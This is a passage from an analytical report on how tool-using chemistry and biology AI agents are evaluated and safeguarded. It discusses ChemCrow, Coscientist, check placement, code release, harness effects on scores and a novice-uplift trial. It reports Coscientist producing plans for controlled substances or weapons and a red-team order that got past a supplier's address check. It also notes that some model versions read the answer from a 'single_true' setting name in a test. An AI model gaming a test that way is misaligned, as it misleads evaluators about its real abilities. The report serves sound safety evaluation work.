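$$\frac{s\,p}{s\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

If one request in 10,000 is dangerous, and the check catches 90% of the dangerous requests but also flags 5% of the harmless ones, only about one warning in 560 would be justified, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. This is presumably why a high similarity score triggers a warning and not a stop. Bran and colleagues report neither the detection rate $s$ nor the false-alarm rate $f$ for their threshold.

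Similarity also has a more basic weakness, because a small change to a molecule can remove its toxicity, and two quite different molecules can do the same harm. Boiko and colleagues noted the same gap in Coscientist, which they thought was less likely to recognise potential misuse of unknown compounds. They suggested screening structures with a machine-learning model first, but they also mentioned existing fears that someone could use toxicity-prediction models to design poisons. A provider could reduce this problem by running the model on its own servers and returning only a decision.

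The other checks have gaps as well. The control lists cover chemical weapons, so most of the drugs in Coscientist's test are not on them. ExplosiveCheck depends on a label that new compounds don't have. It also looks up one substance at a time, so it can miss two substances that lack the label but react violently when mixed. SafetySummary lets GPT-4 fill in missing data as long as it discloses this, so the overview relies most on the model's memory for the substances with the least published information.

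### Where a check can sit

At least five parties, each with different information, could intervene between a request and a finished chemical: the model's developer, whoever runs the scaffold, the companies that provide the tools, the laboratory and the supplier of the ingredients.

| Place | What it can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The wording of the request and the conversation | Refusals vary with context |
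| Scaffold | Every tool call and its result | Whoever runs the code can change it |
| Tool provider | Each structure a user submits, across many requests | Little information about the purpose |
| Cloud laboratory | The full procedure, the materials and the customer | Covers only its own customers |
| Chemical supplier | The order, the buyer and the address | Little information about what the buyer will make |

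OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse some requests. It also built classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, to monitor how customers use the model. Monitoring can reveal a pattern across requests that each look ordinary. It works even when the customer has built the scaffold, because the scaffold still has to send every prompt to OpenAI.

Tool providers have had less attention, although some are well placed to help prevent misuse. IBM's synthesis planner receives the structure of every molecule that ChemCrow submits, and users have to register. IBM could therefore refuse a target or close an account. Bran and colleagues don't discuss whether it does either.

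Boiko and colleagues consider a fully monitored cloud laboratory safer than machines that anyone can operate remotely, because the major companies screen and supervise their customers' experiments. This is plausible, since staff have to stock the ingredients and can stop a run. But the dual-use study contains no evidence for this, because the group never submitted any of the four plans to a laboratory. Emerald Cloud Lab's staff had helped with the project, and one of them became an author of the *Nature* version, so the assessment is not entirely independent.

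The red-team exercise included a small test of the last place in the table. The tester tried to buy one of the compounds that GPT-4 had proposed. The supplier refused to ship to a residential address and asked for a university or laboratory one, yet the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had made a mistake or knew that the tester was an academic. It concluded that buyers face some difficulty, and that more suppliers and countries need study. One order, placed by a real academic for a compound related to a cancer drug, is almost no evidence of how suppliers treat suspicious orders.

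Unlike software checks, checks on materials and equipment apply to everyone who wants to make something, with or without AI. In its section on weapons, OpenAI calls information only one ingredient and notes that export controls and licences often make materials and equipment hard to get. But these checks come late and also slow down legitimate research.

Several imperfect checks add up to a good one only if they tend to miss different requests. If each of $k$ checks misses a share $m$ of dangerous requests, and they miss them independently, the share that passes all of them is $m^k$. Three checks that each miss 20% would let through only 0.8%. But if all three consult the same control list, and miss 20% because those requests involve compounds that are not on it, the same requests pass every check and 20% still get through. Bran and colleagues describe a version of this problem in the preprint,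 noting that a synthesis company would have no toxicity data on a new compound and might therefore accept the order. Another check helps most when it uses different information, such as who the customer is.

ChemCrow asks the user for permission before the robot starts. This can prevent accidents but not deliberate misuse, because the user who approves the run also requested it. Boiko and colleagues recommend that specialists review potentially sensitive experiments, which would address both accidents and misuse as long as the specialist isn't the user.

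### Publishing the code or withholding it

The two groups described similar risks in April 2023 but made different decisions about releasing their code. Bran and colleagues released a Python package with 12 of ChemCrow's tools, along with the logs of their experiments. Boiko and colleagues withheld Coscientist's full code, data and prompts, and published only a simpler implementation.

Safety only partly determined how ChemCrow was released. The package's PyPI description attributes the missing tools to "API usage restrictions", meaning the terms on which other companies offer their services. In the journal article, Bran and colleagues favour openness because it lets the research community oversee the work and give feedback. They also argue that ChemCrow's risks are similar to those of using its tools one by one, so extensive safeguards are "not currently essential". In the abstract of their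 first preprint, they had warned of "a significant risk of misuse".

The safety tools may explain some of this change, but the argument about individual tools is hard to reconcile with Bran and colleagues' other claim that ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If it lets non-experts do chemistry that they could not have done with the separate programs, then giving them ChemCrow carries different risks from giving them those programs. The argument works better for trained chemists, who could have used the programs anyway. Which group matters more depends on who is likely to misuse such a system, and neither research team studied that.

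There are other, stronger arguments for openness. Because the logs were published, outsiders know that a person helped the robot with Takemoto's catalyst and that ChemCrow's summary of the DEET run was wrong. Other researchers could also build on the tools, as ChemToolAgent's developers did. The main drawback is that the developers can't recall a release or enforce its safety checks. Users still have to supply their own keys for OpenAI's models, so in the standard set-up OpenAI can monitor the requests.

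Boiko and colleagues had reason to be cautious because their own test had produced four plans for controlled substances or weapons. Withholding the code gave model developers time to improve refusals before others could copy the system, but it also means that nobody outside the group can repeat the 11 prompts on the original system or add the missing run without tools.

The decision probably gave little protection. In the statement explaining it, Boiko and colleagues write that others can reproduce their results with existing software for building agents. The preprint and the article also describe the system's design in some detail, as scientific papers should. Later groups built agents with far more tools, and Anthropic's hardware standard has made laboratory instruments easier to connect. A missing scaffold is therefore no longer much of an obstacle, and the checks that remain useful are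 those that model developers, tool providers, laboratories and suppliers control.

In April 2023, Boiko and colleagues promised to release Coscientist's code, data and prompts with later versions of their paper. By December, they had made the full release depend on US regulation. They did not specify which rules would be enough, so outsiders cannot tell when the condition has been met.

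## What a test without tools can and cannot show

The reasoning behind OpenAI's advice in 2023 to test models as parts of larger systems can be set out in four lines:

1. A bare-model score measures one configuration of the model.
2. Users can add tools after the model's release.
3. Tools raise performance on some tasks.
4. A low bare-model score therefore doesn't limit what the model can help someone do.

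Let $C$ be the set of configurations that a user could set up, $c_0$ the bare model, and $S(c)$ the score of configuration $c$ on some task. The most that a determined user can get from the model is

$$S_{\max} = \max_{c \in C} S(c) \;\ge\; S(c_0)$$

A model's score without tools is a lower bound on what it can do with them. A high score is enough to show that the model has an ability, and connecting it to a database won't take that ability away, but a low score doesn't show whether the model could do the task with tools. To set an upper bound, an evaluator would have to know the most that tools could add. The largest gain on Crucible Bench was 0.328, but that result applies only to the 14 models and one collection of 75 tools tested.

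### Testing the premises

Tools are only part of the configuration being tested, which also includes the prompt, the time allowed for reasoning and the model's readiness to refuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of 60 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory knowledge. Astra answered 38 correctly, or 63.33%, well below the experts' 80%, but it declined to answer many of the questions fully. OpenAI counts such refusals as right answers to avoid underestimating what someone could get by bypassing them. This adds 16 right answers and raises the score to 90%, above the expert baseline, with no change in the model's knowledge.

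How far the second premise holds depends on how people access the model. Anyone who downloads an open model can connect it to whatever they like, but the owners of hosted models and cloud laboratories can refuse users. The premise is therefore stronger for software than for instruments.

Developers also add tools themselves. In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which could use outside data sources and applications. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. OpenAI published Astra's system card on 3 September 2026, and on 29 September it added an appendix about a different product, "dots", which are always-on agents that run on Astra.

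Benchmarks run with and without tools support the third premise for ordinary chemistry. But a safety assessment has to establish whether tools help with at least one task that matters for serious harm. The evidence that they do is weaker, because the published misuse tests of 2023 didn't repeat the same tasks without tools. It is still reasonable to infer from ordinary chemistry that they help, since converting names, planning a route and checking a catalogue are the same operations whatever the molecule is for.

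### How large a scaffold effect can be

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple games whose rules and goals the player has to discover. In September 2026 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs it, tested GPT-6 Astra with two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses, and published both sets of scores on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between requests and condenses long histories.

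| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The best score is 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other. The better result cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Raising reasoning effort from low to maximum added 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one point in the adapter, so a study of whether longer reasoning helps would have reached opposite conclusions depending on the harness.

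Neither harness supplied a database, a calculator or any outside information about the games. The adapter only let Astra keep more of its own earlier work. The 37-point difference was measured on games, and a scaffold might matter more or less on a chemistry test. But it does show that an evaluator can miss a large part of a model's ability for reasons other than a missing tool.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when the models run in different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* says news reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. About 55 points of the 92-point difference therefore separate the two models in the same harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness.

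Starting from Sol would change the split. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that keeping Sol's reasoning and condensing its history tripled its scores. If Sol's 7.8% had also tripled, it would have reached about 23%, a gain of roughly 16 points, compared with Astra's gain of 37 from the same kind of change. Astra, the stronger model, would then have gained more from the scaffold, as capability multiplication in the strict sense requires. This comparison is rough because the tripling may refer to a different set of games.

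ARC Prize plans to report and label results from both harnesses because the Standard harness shows how models compare under equal conditions, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. In chemistry, a bare-model test is useful for comparing models under equal conditions. It is also inexpensive and can be repeated years later, when half of an agent's tools may have stopped working.

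A bare-model score can also help decide where to put a safeguard. If a model can do a harmful task only with a particular planner, the planner's provider can help prevent it. If the model does the task just as well without it, checks on the planner won't help much, and the developer has to rely on refusals and monitoring.

### If the tools were available anyway

People could already use chemistry software, catalogues and search engines before language models existed, so an assessment should count only what the model adds. This is why $S_{\text{tools}}$ belongs in the comparison. The need to isolate the model's contribution doesn't justify testing the bare model, because a bare-model score doesn't measure what the model adds to the tools.

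Suppose a model alone completes 10% of a set of tasks. In one case, a person with the tools completes 30% of them without the model and 60% with it. In another, the person completes 60% with or without the model. The model adds 30 points in the first case and nothing in the second, but its score without tools is 10% in both.

OpenAI includes a baseline of this kind in some of its biology tests. In one test, the model ranks altered virus shells, of a type used in gene therapy, by how well they assemble. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect order and about 0 for a random one. A simple method based on ESM-2, a freely available model of protein sequences, scores 0.288. Astra scored 0.528 with Python, web search and numerical descriptions of the sequences from an ESM model. So Astra improved on that simple use of the free tool, though a good data scientist with the same files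 might have done so too.

The opposite happened in a DNA design test. OpenAI compared Astra's designs with those of Ledidi, a free design program, and Astra's won only 11.27% of the time. A person who can run Ledidi would gain little from Astra on this task. (Other prediction models judged the designs, with no laboratory measurement, which is one reason OpenAI is retiring the test.)

What counts as available also depends on the person's training, as it did with ChemCrow's programs. Fortune (2025) quotes a claim, made when ChatGPT agent came out, that it "may have been true in 2024" that models provided only what search could find, but that this was no longer true. Testing that claim requires comparing two groups of similar people with the same internet access, only one of which also has the models, because scores on question sets can't settle it.

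### When tools lower the score

The most a user could achieve, $S_{\max}$, is the score of the best configuration, and a user can always switch the tools off. Adding tools to a safety test therefore cannot hide a danger by lowering $S_{\max}$, even though ChemToolAgent's agents did worse than the bare models on exam questions.

The objection is stronger when the test is meant to estimate what an ordinary user would achieve. Suppose that tools raise a model's score from 10% to 70% on half the tasks and lower it from 80% to 70% on the other half. Always using the tools gives 70%, and never using them gives 45%. Someone who knows which tasks need the tools gets 75%, while someone who decides by tossing a coin gets 57.5%. Because the result depends on the user's experience, a score is easier to interpret if the evaluator states which of these users it represents.

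A clumsy scaffold's low score could also pass for reassurance, so an evaluator should not test *only* with tools.

Tools can also raise a score for the wrong reason. In one of OpenAI's tests, the model had to identify which of five candidate proteins bind to a target, without being told how many did. Some earlier versions of the model worked out that there was exactly one from the phrase "single_true" in the name of a setting in the test environment. A model that can only answer questions couldn't have seen that name. An evaluator who gives a model a computer therefore has to read the logs as well as the scores.

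### Nobody can try every tool

ChemCrow's 18 tools allow $2^{18} = 262{,}144$ possible selections, and Crucible Bench's 75 allow about $4 \times 10^{22}$, not counting different prompts or orders of calls. Exhaustive testing is impossible, and new tools will appear after the test.

Evaluators can still learn a good deal from just 77 configurations of the 75 tools: one with all the tools, one with none, and 75 that each leave out one tool. But if two databases contain the same information, removing either one changes nothing, so both look useless even though the agent needs one of them. Removing tools in groups, such as all the databases at once, solves most of this problem.

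Searching for the best configuration creates an error in the other direction, because the winner is partly lucky. Suppose that 20 configurations all have a true success rate of 50% and each answers 100 different questions. The standard error of each score is 5 points, and the best of 20 such scores will on average be about 1.87 standard errors too high:

$$50 + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59\%$$

An evaluator who reports 59% would overstate the gain from elicitation by nine points. Rerunning the winning configuration on new questions corrects this.

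Another approach is to change the model instead of the tools. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI further trained its open gpt-oss models to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then tested them to estimate how dangerous they could become. This is a sensible response to premise 2, since anyone with the model's files could do the same. It gives a better estimate of what the model can contribute, but an evaluator still has to choose which tools to connect to the retrained model.

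Choosing which tools to include in a test is a matter of judgement. An evaluator can describe the people who might misuse the model, list the software and services they could realistically get, and test the model with those. The result will be a higher minimum estimate of the model's capabilities than a test without tools gives, but it still won't establish the maximum. OpenAI calls its own results "a lower bound on potential capabilities".

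### From a good answer to a finished experiment

Even a perfect system score does not by itself show that the system is dangerous, because someone who wants to make a chemical still has to get the ingredients and equipment, carry out the procedure and notice when it goes wrong. The best evidence on how much models help with physical work comes from biology. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience.

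All the participants could use the internet. A random half, 77 people, could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They worked alone, without instructions, on tasks that represented the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff who didn't know which group a sample came from assessed the results.

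| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence of three tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
| Succeeded at cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The models made no detectable difference to the main outcome. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or multiplying it by about two and a half. Hong and colleagues had planned for rates of 40.4% and 18.8%, but there were only nine successes in total, so the trial had little power. A trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate from 6.6% to about 12%, only 36% of the time.

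Other measures suggest a modest benefit. People with models succeeded at cell culture about six days earlier on average, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. In an analysis added afterwards that combined all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models multiply success at a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, which includes the possibility of no effect.

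The details help explain why good benchmark scores didn't lead to finished experiments. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, presumably because a video shows what sterile technique or a healthy cell looks like. Participants who used the models more did not do better. In the cloning task, which involves joining pieces of DNA, the models often gave wrong sequences and reagents, and participants with models requested the right materials no more often than those without.

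Tools could plausibly reduce that last failure. Ordinary software compares sequences exactly and reliably, and an agent connected to it might have caught the errors. The agent would not have helped anyone do the laboratory work by hand. To avoid doing that work, a novice would need a robot stocked with the right materials or a laboratory company willing to run the experiment.

The trial is limited evidence about chemistry agents. It tested biology, with models from mid-2025, and no participant had a laboratory agent. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, so the trial does not show how many people could have got that far by themselves. Hong and colleagues also warn against using their results to estimate the effect of added scaffolds or of tools that automate laboratory work. The trial does support the objection in one respect, since it shows that a large gain on written questions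 can shrink to a small or undetectable one in the laboratory.

### The case that AI lowers the barrier to chemical weapons

Anthropic and OpenAI nevertheless treat their current models as if they could help people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, defines a threshold called CB-1. A model crosses it if it can significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or obtain, and use, such weapons with potential for catastrophic damage. Anthropic finds it hard to say whether Mythos 5.1 crosses this threshold and assumes that it does. OpenAI does the same with its High threshold, which covers giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

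The case for this precaution is that a would-be attacker lacks several things, and AI can supply more of them than earlier software could. A model can explain a paper to someone who couldn't otherwise understand it, suggest why an experiment failed, and operate programs that used to require training. As automated laboratories spread, attackers may also need less manual skill. On three of OpenAI's four tests of laboratory knowledge, Astra did better than four fifths of the experts or matched their consensus, if refusals are counted as correct answers.

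However, a model can't create materials, and novices are poorly equipped to notice its errors. Anthropic's red teamers found mistakes of a factor of ten or more, as well as guessed figures for yields and doses. Users who knew how to challenge the model caught such errors more often, while the others kept them in their work. This agrees with Hong and colleagues' suggestion that experts can get much more out of a model than beginners.

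Users' reports are weak evidence of whether a model helped them. In a planning exercise that Anthropic describes, seven of nine participants thought their task, a defence against an engineered crop disease, would have been impossible without the model. But in Hong and colleagues' trial, people without models became more convinced over the weeks that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped.

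Experiments in biology and chemistry also fail in different ways. Cells die if someone contaminates them, while a chemical reaction may tolerate rough handling or be extremely dangerous to the person doing it. So the trial's numbers can't be used to estimate the risk in chemistry, which could be higher or lower. The precaution seems justified, because the possible harm is severe and the trial is too small to rule out a substantial effect. No comparable measurement supports the claim that AI has already lowered the barrier by a known amount.

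### What developers supplied in 2026

The two system cards describe the tools in quite different detail.

| Developer and test | Tools or data supplied | Comparison without the model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, four tests of laboratory knowledge | None named | Expert scores |
| OpenAI, virus-shell ranking | Python, a computing environment, web search, ESM data | ESM-2, 0.288 |
| OpenAI, evolution of a bacterial virus | Python, sequence-analysis tools, three families of biological models | A forecast from earlier mutations |
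| Anthropic, expert red teaming | Web search and "research tools" | A scale that starts at textbooks and simple search |
| Anthropic, RNA design | Not given in the summary of tests | 57 human participants |

OpenAI names the tools for some tests, but doesn't report the same tests without them. Astra's 0.528 on virus shells is therefore a score for the model and its tools together, and nobody can tell from it how much Python or web search contributed. Anthropic's phrase "research tools" is too vague for another group to repeat the test.

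Chemistry gets much less attention than biology in both cards. All of OpenAI's capability tests in this category are biological. The company explains that biological threats could be more severe, and it uses its biology results as an indicator for chemistry. That is a defensible way to set priorities, but good predictions about proteins are little evidence of whether a model can use a synthesis planner and a supplier's catalogue. The automated tests in Anthropic's assessment of weapons risk are also biological. Anthropic has an organic chemistry benchmark, but lists it with the model's general scientific abilities.

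Anthropic's direct evidence on chemical weapons comes from a few experts who tried to develop scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts gave it a 3, meaning it was comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. A third gave it a 0, meaning it offered nothing useful beyond textbooks and simple searches. The average is 2, which none of them gave. The experts may have tried different problems or differed in how well they used the model, and having someone else repeat one expert's task would help show which.

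For known weapons, better tests would probably not change what either company does, since both already apply the stricter safeguards. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, notes that the assessment therefore concentrates on whether a model can replace or greatly speed up expert researchers. Anthropic's threshold for this is CB-2, and OpenAI's nearest equivalent is "Critical". Both companies concluded that their models had not reached these thresholds, but a low score on a test with too few tools can't support that conclusion by itself. Anthropic has other grounds, such as the model's poor strategic judgement and lack of new ideas, which more software would be less likely to fix.

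OpenAI's cybersecurity tests went much further, giving Astra web access, standard research tools such as debuggers, up to 64 subordinate agents and many hours to attack real software. OpenAI's summary of the Critical level describes what Astra can do "with the right tools and access", so it treats the tools as part of the capability. An equivalent chemistry test would give the model a harmless target, a planner, a catalogue and a simulated or closely supervised laboratory.

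### What the rules ask for

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), whose safety and security chapter covers testing. According to the summary in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. These methods must match both the abilities of people who might misuse the model and the way the model is expected to be used. Examples include scaffolds and tools, further training, better prompts and more computing time per answer.

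This makes a bare-model test insufficient on its own for any model that people will use as an agent. It also helps evaluators choose among the many possible combinations of tools, because they can start from the likely users. The European Commission adds in its guidance on agents that a model's use of tools can be decisive when the Commission designates a model as posing systemic risk. But a developer could satisfy a requirement to elicit a model's capabilities well with one well-equipped run, which would not show whether the model or the tools produced the result.

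The companies' own policies deal with tools mainly through the timing of tests. Anthropic's August 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.1 gave two conditions for a full new assessment. The first was a notably more capable model, defined as a fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of the resources behind a model's training. The second was six months' worth of accumulated improvements in further training and elicitation, which allowed for a model becoming more capable without being replaced. Under its newer policy, Anthropic expects to publish a risk report on its models every three to six months. In practice, the six-month condition and the reporting schedule both follow the calendar, so a new tool can become available the day after a report.

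### What an evaluation report should state

Four additions would let a reader judge how much a result depends on tools, and none of them requires publishing hazardous details.

An evaluation report should give the name and version of each tool supplied, what it can reach, the limits on time and number of calls, and the instructions in the scaffold. "Research tools" is too vague, and "web search" can mean ten pages of text or a short summary written by another model. The report should also state whether the model could refuse and how the evaluators counted refusals.

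Evaluators should test the same model on the same tasks with and without tools, several times each, and list the scores by task. They should give the number of questions next to each percentage, because a five-point difference on a 60-question test is three answers. If the tools include a way to run code, a run with only that tool would show how much of any improvement comes from ordinary programming. If the evaluators tried several scaffolds, they should report how many and confirm the best one on new questions.

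For a prediction task, the tools-only baseline can be a standard program run with sensible settings, as in OpenAI's virus-shell test. For longer tasks, it has to be a person or a script, and the report should describe the person's training and the time allowed. An assessment of how much a model helps novices needs a novice as the baseline.

A fixed date for retesting is a useful backstop, but the report should also name events that would trigger a retest: a new kind of tool, a connection to laboratory instruments, a scaffold that keeps more of the model's work, or a clear rise in scores on a small set of tasks that the developer reruns every month. The closer a model is to the threshold, the more sensitive these triggers should be. Astra scored 0.528 on the virus-shell test, which is 0.072 below the level that OpenAI provisionally treats as a warning sign. A better protein model than the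 one supplied might close that gap without any change to Astra, so the release of one would be a reason to run the test again.
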